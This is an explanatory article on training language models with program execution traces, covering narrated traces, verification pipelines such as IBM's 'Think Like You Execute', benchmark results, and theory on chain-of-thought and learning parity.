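# Training language models to reason with program execution traces

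## What an execution trace is and how it differs from other reasoning data

An execution trace is a record of one run of a computer program. It lists the lines that the computer executed, in order, with the values of the program's variables after each line. Programmers have long used traces to find bugs. In recent years researchers have also used them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn to produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Traces appeal to researchers because they are worked examples in which every step is right, since a computer carried the steps out. It is less clear whether models trained on traces improve because the steps are right, and whether the improvement carries over to problems unrelated to code.

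A short Python function shows what a trace looks like. It takes a list of numbers and finds the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of the list, or 0 if no stretch has a positive sum.

```
1  def best_run(xs):
2      run = 0
3      best = 0
4      for x in xs:
5          run = max(0, run + x)
6          best = max(best, run)
7      return best
```

The variable `run` holds a running total that falls back to 0 whenever it would go negative, and `best` holds the highest value that `run` has reached. For the list [3, -5, 4, 2], `run` goes 3, 0, 4, 6 and `best` goes 3, 3, 4, 6. The function returns 6, the total of the last two numbers. The raw trace of that run, leaving out `xs`, which never changes, is:

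```
line  code                     x    run  best
2     run = 0                  -    0    -
3     best = 0                 -    0    0
4     for x in xs              3    0    0
5     run = max(0, run + x)    3    3    0
6     best = max(best, run)    3    3    3
4     for x in xs              -5   3    3
5     run = max(0, run + x)    -5   0    3
6     best = max(best, run)    -5   0    3
4     for x in xs              4    0    3
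5     run = max(0, run + x)    4    4    3
6     best = max(best, run)    4    4    4
4     for x in xs              2    4    4
5     run = max(0, run + x)    2    6    4
6     best = max(best, run)    2    6    6
4     for x in xs (list ends)  2    6    6
7     return best              returns 6
```

Each row gives one program state, meaning the position in the code and the values of all the variables at one moment. The seven lines of source code produce sixteen rows, and each additional number in the list would add three more.

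Python has a built-in hook for collecting these records, `sys.settrace`. As Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, the interpreter calls a function the programmer chooses whenever execution reaches a new line, enters or leaves a function, or hits an error. It passes that function the current line and the local variables. Because the call for a line comes before the line runs, the line's effects are first visible at the next call.

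The trace accurately records what this program did with this input, but that doesn't show that the program solves the problem. Had the programmer typed `min` for `max` in line 6, `best` would have stayed at 0 throughout, and the trace would consist of sixteen accurate rows leading to a wrong answer. A trace also leaves out the reasons behind its values, such as why a negative total is worth throwing away. To supply those reasons, researchers often have a language model rewrite the trace in ordinary language, as a narrated trace, which some of them then check against the recorded values.

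### How models learn to write out their steps

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. For the example, it might begin "start at 0; adding 3 gives 3; adding -5 would give -2, so go back to 0". In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked solutions of this kind into the prompt of a model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With this prompt and no further training, the model beat the best earlier system on a set of math word problems.

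Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model itself. The developer collects questions with example solutions and trains the model to reproduce the solutions by making each next word of the example more probable. Including the solution steps can help a good deal. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 percent of the test problems when fine-tuned on full written solutions, but only 5.2 percent when trained to give just the final answer. However, SFT does not check whether the steps are correct, so the model learns to imitate mistakes as readily as anything else in the examples.

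In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores each one by comparing its final answer with the known one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. A score that depends only on the final answer is an outcome reward. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that prominent published recipes work this way. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, was rewarded for giving the right answer in the right format, whatever its reasoning contained. A step reward also depends on whether the intermediate states are right, and an execution trace supplies the correct states to check them against.

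Two exercises are very common in this research. In output prediction, the model sees a program and an input and must state what the program returns, without running it. In input prediction, it sees the program and an output and must find an input that would produce it. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) grades both by running the code. For `best_run` and the list [3, -5, 4, 2], the only correct output is 6, but any input that yields 6 is a correct answer to the reverse question, such as [6], [4, 2] or the original list.

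The benchmarks that recur in these studies are:

- CRUXEval, the set that Gu and colleagues built: 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, used for both output and input prediction. In early 2024 the best setup, GPT-4 with a chain of thought, got 81 percent of outputs and 75 percent of inputs.
- LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Studies such as *CodeReasoner* (2025) use its programs for prediction exercises like CRUXEval's.
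- GSM8K, about 8,500 grade-school word problems with human-written solutions of two to eight steps, which Cobbe and colleagues released.
- MATH, a set of harder problems from high-school competitions.
- BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, a mix of logic, counting and language puzzles chosen because earlier models did badly on them.
- GPQA, multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models had passed 90 percent on GSM8K and MATH by early 2025. These benchmarks remain useful mainly for comparing training methods on small models.

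### Three sources of reasoning data

| Source | Cost | Scale | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions written by people | Paid labor for every step, and more to check it | Thousands of problems | Badly posed questions, and slips that later datasets copy |
| Model-written chains with a right final answer | Computing time, plus a known answer for each question | As many problems as the model can solve | Wrong steps that still reach the right answer |
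| Execution traces | Computing time, plus a program that runs and inputs for it | Hundreds of thousands of runs and up | A program that does not fit the problem |

GSM8K is a good example of careful human writing. After quality control, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of its problems had serious errors. Vendrow and colleagues later estimated that about 5 percent were faulty. Many of these faults are in the questions rather than the solutions. For example, a problem about cows changes the number of stalls from ten to twenty halfway through. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces reasoning errors from GSM8K into later benchmarks that reused its material.

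The bigger obstacle is the cost of human annotation. The dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) required 1,085,590 human judgments of individual steps across 101,599 solutions. Harder mathematics requires annotators with rarer expertise. For *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of reasoning errors, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level training and assigned at least three to each solution. They still discarded about 30 percent of the material, mostly because the annotators could not agree.

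Having a model write the solutions avoids most of this expense. The standard method comes from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). A model attempts every question in a set, and the developer keeps the chains that end in the right answer, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats with the improved model. When the model fails a question, the developer gives it the correct answer as a hint, and it works backward to write a justification. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes a simpler related method, in which the developer samples many chains for each problem and keeps those with correct answers.

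Zelikman and colleagues assume that chains that reach the right answer are better than chains that miss it. This is reasonable on average, but their filter can keep chains with wrong steps. Suppose a model working through `best_run` wrongly resets `best` to 0 at the second number, then writes 4 at the third and 6 at the fourth, and ends on the correct answer. The filter keeps this chain because it checks only the final answer.

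Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens. Among model-written solutions with correct final answers, their annotators found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of those for GSM8K, 18.8 percent for MATH, and 32.2 and 51.8 percent for two sets of olympiad-level problems. The models date from 2024 and were much weaker than today's, but all of them made hidden errors more often on harder problems.

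In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted correct answers reached by unsound reasoning into six types. In one, a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In another, it finds x = -5 when x is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. The "miracle steps" of the title are places where a failing derivation jumps to the correct result, probably in part because the model had memorized it. An outcome reward scores all of these the same as sound solutions. On a set of 32 questions, even GPT-5 used unsound reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers. The researchers had picked those questions because a smaller model kept getting them right for bad reasons, so the rate is not a good estimate for ordinary problems.

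Some evidence points the other way. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model learned logic problems from an outcome reward alone, and 94.6 percent of the steps in its correct answers were valid, against 98.2 percent for a model trained directly on correct proofs. A wrong step may also do no harm. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped which steps in a chain depend on which and found that most errors were on branches that the final answer never used. The leak is real and grows with difficulty, but whether it harms a student model trained on leaky data has to be tested.

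Execution traces don't need the filter. Anyone with a program, an input and an interpreter can produce one by running the code, so datasets can be large. Beck and colleagues note that one model from Meta trained on traces from more than 120 million functions. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (Jung, Zhou and Chen, 2025) compares narrated traces with chains that a model wrote unaided. OpenAI's o3 judged a random sample of 200 and rated the intermediate steps correct in 91.5 percent of the narrated traces and 73.0 percent of the unaided chains. Narrated traces can contain errors because a model wrote the narration, and the guarantee covers only the raw record. The judge can also make mistakes.

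The approach also works only where someone can state the problem as a program. Training a model on correct steps does not guarantee that the steps it writes will be correct. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models only on valid solutions to synthetic word problems, then tested them on longer problems than any in the training set. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of the correct final answers came from solutions with invalid steps. More than half of those invalid solutions had no arithmetic errors and failed only because they combined the wrong quantities.

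### Training on traces versus running the code

A model with a code tool can write a program, send it to an interpreter and read back the result. Cobbe and colleagues used an early version of this in 2021, when a calculator filled in the arithmetic while their model wrote its solution. Coding agents now do it routinely. Training on traces, by contrast, changes the model's parameters beforehand. The model has no interpreter when it answers, so it has to produce the program's states itself.

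If a program runs, an interpreter gives its output more reliably and with less compute than any model, so predicting the output has little practical value in itself. Beck and colleagues give several reasons to want the skill anyway. Some code is unfinished, will not run, or needs an environment that is unavailable. A model can also work backward from a state to inputs that might have caused it, which an ordinary interpreter cannot do. Jung and colleagues give the most ambitious reason for training on traces, and the hardest to confirm. They hope that practice in following a computation exactly will make a model a better reasoner in general, including on questions with no program to run.

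Current models have not mastered the skill either. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested seven model settings, without tools, on 400 cases from Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, correctly predicted 93.0 percent of final outputs on short runs and 77.0 percent on longer ones. It was right 65.5 percent of the time when asked for the values of several variables partway through a loop. In the example, the final output is the 6, and the values partway through are those of `run` and `best` after the third number. The drop has more than one possible cause, because the longer inputs also change the values involved and the questions about variables require a stricter answer format. With reasoning set to its minimum, the same model scored 46.2 percent on short runs and 7.8 percent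 on the questions about variables.

### Early work: 2014 and 2021

Researchers were training neural networks to execute programs before today's language models existed. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a network of about 2.5 million parameters to read short generated programs one character at a time and predict their output. A typical program set a variable to 8584, added 920 to it eight times, added two more constants and printed 25011. Each training example contained the program text and the final number, but no intermediate states.

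The network learned poorly when training began at full difficulty. Starting with easy programs and gradually increasing the difficulty sometimes produced even worse results. Combining that gradual increase with programs of every difficulty throughout training worked best, and brought the network to 99 percent accuracy on adding two nine-digit numbers. That figure somewhat overstates the network's ability, because Zaremba and Sutskever gave it the correct preceding digits when they scored each digit, so an early mistake could not affect later ones.

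In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) added the missing states. They trained a 137-billion-parameter model to write a "scratchpad" containing each executed line of code followed by the values of the local variables, much like the table for `best_run`. They argued that a model answering in one go has a fixed amount of computation, however long the program runs, and that writing out the states gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results.

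On simple synthetic programs, the fine-tuned model predicted 41.5 percent of outputs correctly with the scratchpad and 20 percent without it. On human-written programs, the result depended on the amount of data. With only 374 training problems, the scratchpad model scored 5.1 percent and direct prediction scored 10.3. Nye and colleagues then had the model write about 17,000 more programs and traced them, whether or not they solved the intended problem. This raised the scratchpad model to 17.3 percent, while direct prediction fell to 5.1. Adding traces from contest submissions and millions of single-line examples raised the scratchpad model to 26.6 percent. Programs that gave wrong answers were evidently still useful for training, because their traces were accurate.

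In the same work, the model with the most trace training became somewhat worse at writing programs, solving 54 percent of a set of tasks, compared with 62 percent for the original model. In a side experiment on addition, Nye and colleagues trained models with a scratchpad and then retrained them to answer directly. These models did no better than models never trained with one. At least for addition, the benefit seems to have come from writing out the steps while answering.

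## How a program run is turned into a checked reasoning example

Nye and colleagues trained their model on program states almost exactly as the interpreter recorded them. Making a checked narrated trace takes more work. The steps are to collect programs, find inputs for them, run them, record the states, discard unusable runs, narrate the rest, check the narrations, and put them into a question-and-answer format. Most of these steps can introduce mistakes, and the later checks catch only some of them.

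### From a program to a trace

Programs come from public code, contest submissions or a language model. *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) extracted about 300,000 Python functions from existing code, along with the imports and helper functions they needed. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead had a model write programs for each of Python's built-in types and methods, using it first alone, then in nested calls, then inside nested loops and conditions. This let the researchers control the programs' difficulty, which existing code does not allow.

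A function needs arguments before it can run, and most public functions come without any. Researchers can reuse inputs from the tests that often accompany contest problems and code repositories. For other code, they ask a language model for inputs or use fuzzing, which means generating many random or slightly altered inputs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues did both and averaged six inputs per function, for more than 1.5 million runs. Tang and colleagues had a model write a first input and then altered it without changing its type. For `best_run`, which takes a list of integers, this might turn [3, -5, 4, 2] into [3, -5, 4].

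Ideally the inputs reach different parts of the program. A common measure is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that an input causes to run, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used it to filter their inputs. This measure is crude. Even the single-number list [3] runs every line of `best_run`, because the branching happens inside the two calls to `max`. An input that forces the running total back to 0 therefore tests something new without increasing line coverage.

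The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. Researchers discard runs that crash, take too long or produce too much output. Tang and colleagues started with 479,458 pairs of program and input and had 393,000 left after this step. To remove easy pairs, they had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each one ten times and kept the 119,358 that it got right no more than three times.

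There are two common ways to record the states. A tracing tool reports every line, as in the table for `best_run`. Alternatively, someone inserts print statements at chosen points. This line could go at the end of the loop:

```
print(f"x={x} run={run} best={best}")
```

For [3, -5, 4, 2], it prints:

```
x=3 run=3 best=3
x=-5 run=0 best=3
x=4 run=4 best=4
x=2 run=6 best=6
```

These four lines replace most of the sixteen rows in the full trace. The inserted code must read the variables without changing them. Researchers usually have a language model decide where to insert the code, as *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) does. Print statements also work in almost any programming language. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) used a model to add 15 to 25 reporting points to each of 4 million files in 14 languages.

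### From a trace to prose

A narrated trace of the example might read:

> I keep a running total and the best total so far, both starting at 0. The 3 brings both to 3. The -5 would take the running total below zero, so I reset it to 0, and the best stays at 3. The 4 brings the running total to 4, which is a new best. The 2 brings both to 6, so the answer is 6.

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for preferring prose. It resembles the reasoning text that models already produce, it can explain what an operation is for, and it can summarize a long, repetitive loop. However, a summary of a loop contains fewer values to compare with the trace.

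Most projects give the narrator model the trace and have it translate the trace into a description. Maimon and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3-32B, for this and discarded every description whose final output was wrong, which left about 80 million. Meta's *CWM* (2025) used the same method. A narrator that is given the right values should make few mistakes, but checking the final output is a weak test because the trace already contains that output. The narrator could misdescribe the middle of the `best_run` trace and still copy the 6 from its last row.

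The alternative is to have a model narrate the code without seeing the trace, then compare the values it gives with the recorded ones. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for many of its algorithmic examples. A match is stronger evidence that the model followed the execution, because it had no record to copy from. But this method discards more attempts and keeps only examples the model could already follow, which skews the data toward easier runs.

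Finally, the researchers turn each narration into a training example by pairing a question with an answer that contains the narration and the correct result. The question is to predict the program's output in a forward example and its input in a backward example. Chen and colleagues converted the narrator's states from a structured data format back into prose because models trained on the structured format produced malformed answers on some unrelated tests.

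### The IBM study

In *Think Like You Execute*, Thakur, Saxena and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) check the intermediate steps of a translated trace as well as its final answer. They began with about 8,000 programming concepts from documentation and other programming resources. One model, Mistral-Small-24B, wrote the problems, five candidate solutions for each, and 25 candidate tests.

Any of these could be wrong, so the team ran every solution on every test and grouped the solutions that passed exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of solutions in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. In one example, four solutions for finding a greatest common divisor passed the same 18 tests, for a score of 72. The team took the shortest, most readable solution from the highest-scoring group and paired it with a test that exercised much of its code. The idea is that independent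 programs and tests are unlikely to agree by mistake. But the team prompted one model to write all five programs in a single response, so the programs were not very independent, and a shared misreading of the problem could also produce agreement.

This stage yielded 85,000 program-test pairs. The team ran each program under pysnooper, a Python tracing tool, and removed clutter such as timestamps, which shortened the traces by about 40 percent. A model then narrated each trace forward and backward.

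To check a narration, a language model extracts the variable names, values and control-flow words from each sentence. The checking program tracks its position in the trace and searches the next 15 entries for each item. It accepts a value that appears there or is already in the program's state. The narration's final answer must also match the test. About 30 percent of narrations failed. In the published example of a failure, a narration of a search for 5 in [1, 3, 5, 7] went wrong at the second comparison and described a branch that the program never took. It also gave the wrong final answer, so checking the output alone would have caught it.

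After removing duplicates, the team had 54,000 examples. It also prepared a set of 25,000 on problems the model had failed before training, and a set of 18,000 of medium or high difficulty. The team fine-tuned two models, IBM's Granite-3.3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right on the first attempt and omits the 18,000-example set.

| Model and training data | LiveCodeBench, output | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input |
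|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, before training | 18.3 | 15.5 | 14.3 |
| Granite, 54,000 forward | 34.1 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Granite, 25,000 forward | 44.9 | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Granite, 25,000 backward | 35.4 | 39.3 | 41.5 |
| Granite, 25,000 both ways | 44.3 | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen, before training | 46.3 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen, 54,000 forward | 66.5 | 58.6 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 25,000 forward | 67.0 | 57.5 | 59.8 |
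| Qwen, 25,000 backward | 57.5 | 50.4 | 61.2 |
| Qwen, 25,000 both ways | 68.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |

All these gains are large, and training in both directions gave the best result in five of the six comparisons. Granite did much better with 25,000 examples than with 54,000, which Thakur and colleagues read as evidence that verification matters more than quantity. But both sets had passed the same checks and differed in size and difficulty, and Qwen did about equally well with either.

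A second experiment is more informative about verification. The team trained Qwen on several kinds of data made from the same 25,000 problems and added HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python function-writing tasks, to the evaluation.

| Training data for Qwen | LiveCodeBench, output | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 62.0 |
| None, with three examples in the prompt | 48.1 | 47.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 |
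| Questions and answers, no reasoning | 52.7 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 69.0 |
| Model-written reasoning picked by a judge model | 59.3 | 54.1 | 55.7 | 75.5 |
| Narrated traces, one solution and one test per problem | 62.1 | 55.8 | 57.2 | 77.0 |
| Full method | 68.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 | 81.5 |

The full method beats judge-picked reasoning by 8.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Switching from judge-picked reasoning to narrated traces added only 2.8 of those points, and choosing programs and tests by agreement added the other 6.1. The table's other three columns show a similar split, so the results support a smaller claim than Thakur and colleagues' conclusion that grounding the reasoning in execution matters most. Even the 2.8 points may not come entirely from better steps, because the judge model also picked the final answers and may have let some wrong ones through.

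The 6.1 points are harder to explain. Thakur and colleagues argue that traces of incorrect programs are unreliable, but a trace of a buggy program still accurately records what that program does, and Nye and colleagues had found such traces useful. The selection step may have helped in other ways, such as by supplying cleaner programs, more revealing tests, or code that fits the problem description in the prompt. The experiment also has no condition that includes the narrations the checker rejected, so we can't tell whether training on those faulty steps would have done any harm.

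After training, the Qwen model's reasoning contained far more specific values and variable names. But how consistent the steps were with the answer barely predicted whether the answer was right. The prediction score was 0.567 after training and 0.502 before, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What "verified" covers

Calling an example "verified" could mean that the program solves the stated problem, that the trace matches the program, that the prose matches the trace, or that someone could have found the steps from the question alone. An example can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

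In most of these datasets, the only evidence that a program solves the problem is that it passes some tests. Suppose the problem that goes with `best_run` requires a stretch of at least one number. The right answer for [-3, -1] is then -1, but the program returns 0. It gives the right answer for every list that contains a zero or a positive number, so it will pass any set of tests without an all-negative list. Random tests can easily miss this error, because if half of all numbers are negative, only about one random ten-number list in a thousand is entirely negative. The trace for [-3, -1] would be accurate and its narration could be faithful, but the example would still teach a wrong answer.

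The sample program in the IBM paper sorts a list by dividing it into chunks, sorting each in a separate thread and merging the results. The agreement method selected this program, and it works on the chosen test, which has four numbers and two threads. But it loses numbers when the list does not divide evenly. Given [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] and two threads, it returns [2, 3, 4, 5]. Thakur and colleagues tested their method on 500 problems with known solutions and found that the program it chose agreed with the known solution 84.9 percent of the time.

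Contest problems have similar trouble, because most contest sites keep their tests private. CodeContests, a large dataset that several trace projects use, contains many tests generated by altering existing ones. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 67.1 percent of these generated tests obeyed their problems' input rules. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems examined, the tests rejected at least 90 percent of correct submissions. This happened partly because some inputs were invalid, and partly because many problems have several right answers and the dataset had no way to recognize the alternatives. To replace the tests, *CodeContests+* used one model to write a program that generates inputs and another to write a program that checks them against the rules.

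Tests also miss some wrong programs. In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the CodeContests tests caught 76.3 percent of wrong programs on a sample of 1,000 problems, and the improved tests from Wang and colleagues caught 85.7 percent. Shi and colleagues then had a model study individual wrong programs and design inputs to break them, which raised the figure to 96.3 percent. A simpler precaution is to test all very small inputs, as *AutoCode* (2025) does alongside large random inputs and deliberately awkward ones. The small inputs would reveal the bug in `best_run`, which fails on the list [-1].

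Tests written by human experts can also miss bugs. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) prioritizes contest submissions that passed all the tests designed by the problem's authors but that other people later showed to be wrong. When a new test fails many programs thought to be correct, it may be unclear whether the test or the programs are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a generated test that lowered the pass rate of supposedly correct solutions to one problem by 7.33 percentage points. Manual inspection showed that the test was valid and the solutions had bugs. For other problems, the generated inputs broke the problems' rules.

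How much the program's correctness matters depends on the task in the example. If the task is to predict what a piece of code returns, the code does not have to solve a problem, and *CWM* deliberately includes incorrect contest solutions. But if the example presents the narration as the solution to a problem stated in words, an incorrect program teaches the model an incorrect solution.

The interpreter guarantees that the trace matches the program, but only for what the tracing tool records. When `best_run` reaches -5, Python adds it to 3, gets -2, and passes that to `max`, which returns 0. The line-by-line trace shows `run` going from 3 to 0, and -2 never appears. The tracer that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues built also skips the inside of imported modules and of functions written in C, such as `max`. *CWM* leaves out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to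 files. A value can therefore change in a trace without any visible cause.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also recorded a more detailed trace, made up of Python's bytecode (the smaller instructions that Python translates each line into) and the temporary values those instructions use. These values would include the -2, but the trace takes more steps to work through. A model working through CRUXEval programs one step at a time needed an average of 38.8 steps when each step was a bytecode instruction, compared with 8.3 when each step was a line of code.

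When a language model inserts the print statements, the trace matches the edited program, so someone still has to confirm that the edits didn't change the program's behavior.

Researchers can check only approximately whether the prose matches the trace. If a narration of `best_run` wrongly gives the running total after the third number as 6 instead of 4, the IBM rule would still accept the sentence, because `run` reaches 6 a few entries later, within the 15-entry window. The rule can also reject a correct statement, such as that 3 plus -5 is -2, because -2 does not appear in the trace. A check on the final output alone would accept both narrations. Comparing the prose with recorded values also cannot test explanations, such as the claim that a negative running total can only lower any sum that continues from it.

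None of these pipelines checks whether someone given only the question could find the steps. A student can carry out `best_run` by adding, comparing and keeping track of two numbers, but to discover the algorithm, they would have to notice that a negative running total never helps a later stretch and can be dropped. Without that idea, they might list all ten stretches of [3, -5, 4, 2] and compare their sums. The narrated trace starts with the running total already in place, because the programmer had the idea before the program ran.

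When the question includes the code, the narration of a program run doesn't need to explain where the plan came from, because the task is to execute the code. But some projects, including *The Imitation Game* (2026), pair the narration with a question in ordinary language. The student model then sees a plan in the first sentence with no explanation of how it was devised. It may learn which plans go with familiar problems without learning how to devise a new one.

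The gap is clearest in backward examples. The IBM prompt instructs the narrator to reason like a detective from the output to the input, and not to mention the input until the last step, but it also supplies the full trace and requires the answer to match the recorded input. In the sample for the sorting program, the narration starts from the output [-2, -1, 0, 3] and "recovers" the unsorted list [-2, 3, -1, 0]. With two threads, any of the 24 orderings of those numbers gives the same output, so the narrator took the original order from the trace and could not have deduced it from the output.

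Tang and colleagues avoid this by accepting any input that produces the required output when they run it. Training on IBM's backward examples alone still raised Granite's score on CRUXEval input prediction from 14.3 to 41.5 percent, and that benchmark also accepts any input that works.

### Practical limits

Runs are most often discarded because they are too long. Maimon and colleagues dropped traces with more than 10,000 recorded events or more than a megabyte of data. Since `best_run` records three events for each number, it would reach the event limit with a list of about 3,300 numbers. Limits on the training text are much tighter. Chen and colleagues discarded examples longer than 8,000 tokens, the word pieces that models read and write. *StepCodeReasoner* discarded any run that printed more than ten lines. With one print per number, `best_run` would exceed that limit on any list longer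 than ten. The resulting datasets consist mostly of short runs, so a model trained on them gets little practice tracking values over thousands of steps.

A program can also produce a different trace each time it runs if it draws random numbers, reads the clock or depends on the timing of several threads. Gupta and colleagues ran every file three times with the same random seed and removed those whose traces were empty or inconsistent, about 75 percent of the total. Some harmless differences still cause problems. The raw trace of the IBM sorting program, for instance, contains memory addresses, which change from run to run and which no model could predict from the code.

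Code that relies on outside software is also hard to include. Gupta and colleagues kept only popular libraries so that the files would run. A program that depends on a private database or a website may not run in a sandbox, and if it does, its trace depends on data that isn't in the student model's input. Traces are therefore easiest to collect from small, self-contained functions, which are not typical of working software.

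Jung and colleagues acknowledge that many questions have no program to trace. Examples are weighing conflicting testimony and judging whether an essay is persuasive. Traces also can't establish much of mathematics, because each trace covers only one input. The run on [3, -5, 4, 2] shows that resetting the total gave the right answer for that list. Showing that it does so for every list requires a proof, however many runs are traced.

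## What theory says about learning from intermediate steps

Nye and colleagues argued informally for training on program states on the grounds that a model that answers at once can do only a fixed amount of computation. Theorists have since made that argument precise and added another about learning. Results on expressive power concern what a model could compute with perfectly set parameters, while results on learnability concern whether training on examples can find such parameters.

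The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the list contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For example, the list 1, 0, 1, 1 has three 1s, so its parity is 1. A program can compute parity by setting a variable to 0 and flipping it each time it reads a 1. Its trace for this list contains the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1, while an answer-only training example contains just the final 1.

### What a transformer can compute

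Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at once. A longer input gives each layer more to do but adds no layers, so the number of operations that can build on one another stays the same. But a program can run for more steps when its input is longer, with each step building on earlier ones.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results limit a transformer that answers in one pass to a class of problems called TC0. These are problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size, with gates that output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. Parity, which is whether a list of bits has an odd number of 1s, is in this class. For four bits, four gates can test whether the list has at least one, two, three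 and four 1s. A final gate combines the results with alternating signs, which for 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1. Under standard conjectures, other step-by-step problems lie outside TC0, such as tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements, or deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes when the model can write intermediate tokens before it answers. For an input of length n and t(n) intermediate tokens, they proved:

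```
TIME(t(n))  ⊆  CoT(t(n))  ⊆  SPACE(t(n) + log n)
```

CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. SPACE is the corresponding set when memory is limited instead of steps. The inclusion of TIME(t(n)) in CoT(t(n)) is the most relevant part for traces, because it means a transformer can imitate t steps of a machine by writing t tokens. Each token records one step, and the transformer looks back through the tokens to find what the machine last wrote at its current position.

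If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, as the trace of `best_run` does, the model can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, including the one that tracks five objects. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

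The left-hand part of the result requires an idealized form of attention (the mechanism transformers use to draw on earlier text) and small changes to the standard transformer design. It also shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

### Why steps can make a function learnable

Parity is easy to compute but can be very hard to learn. In the version theorists usually study, only the bits in a certain subset count, and the learner does not know which subset. With four bits, there are 16 possible subsets. Suppose all four bits count, and the learner sees 1, 0, 1, 1 with the answer 1. That rules out 8 of the 16 subsets. If the learner also sees the running parity after each bit, 14 are ruled out. The running parity changes at the first, third and fourth bits, so those bits must count. The second bit is 0, which leaves the parity unchanged whether or not that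 bit counts, so the learner needs another example to find out.

Neural networks have more serious trouble learning from the answers alone. They usually learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each in a direction that reduces the error. But a network that has found every relevant bit except one is right on exactly half of all inputs. Getting closer to the right subset doesn't reduce the error, so the gradient gives no useful direction. With the running parities, each step depends only on the previous parity and one new bit, which the network can learn easily. The difficulty with answers alone comes from the training method, since a conventional algorithm can find the subset from error-free answers by solving a set of linear equations.

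Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved a version of this for a simple recurrent network. Their steps are the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of pairs. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the steps are 1 and 0, followed by the answer 1. With these steps, the number of training updates needed grows polynomially with the number of bits. Without them, the error stays near 50 percent unless the number of updates grows exponentially. This negative result does not cover every kind of gradient training, and some methods with specially designed starting parameters can learn parity from answers alone. Wies and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer on the 32-bit problem. It learned easily with steps but learned nothing without them in more than 2 million updates. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*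 (2026) derives a similar contrast for transformers when the answer depends on every bit.

During training, these networks continue from correct earlier steps, but afterward they must continue from their own. Wies and colleagues proved that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. With 50 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent at each, at most 5 percent of answers are wrong. In experiments on 64-bit inputs, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) found that small transformers had to keep errors from accumulating to learn parity. They succeeded when they continued from correct steps during training, or when they checked their own steps for consistency.

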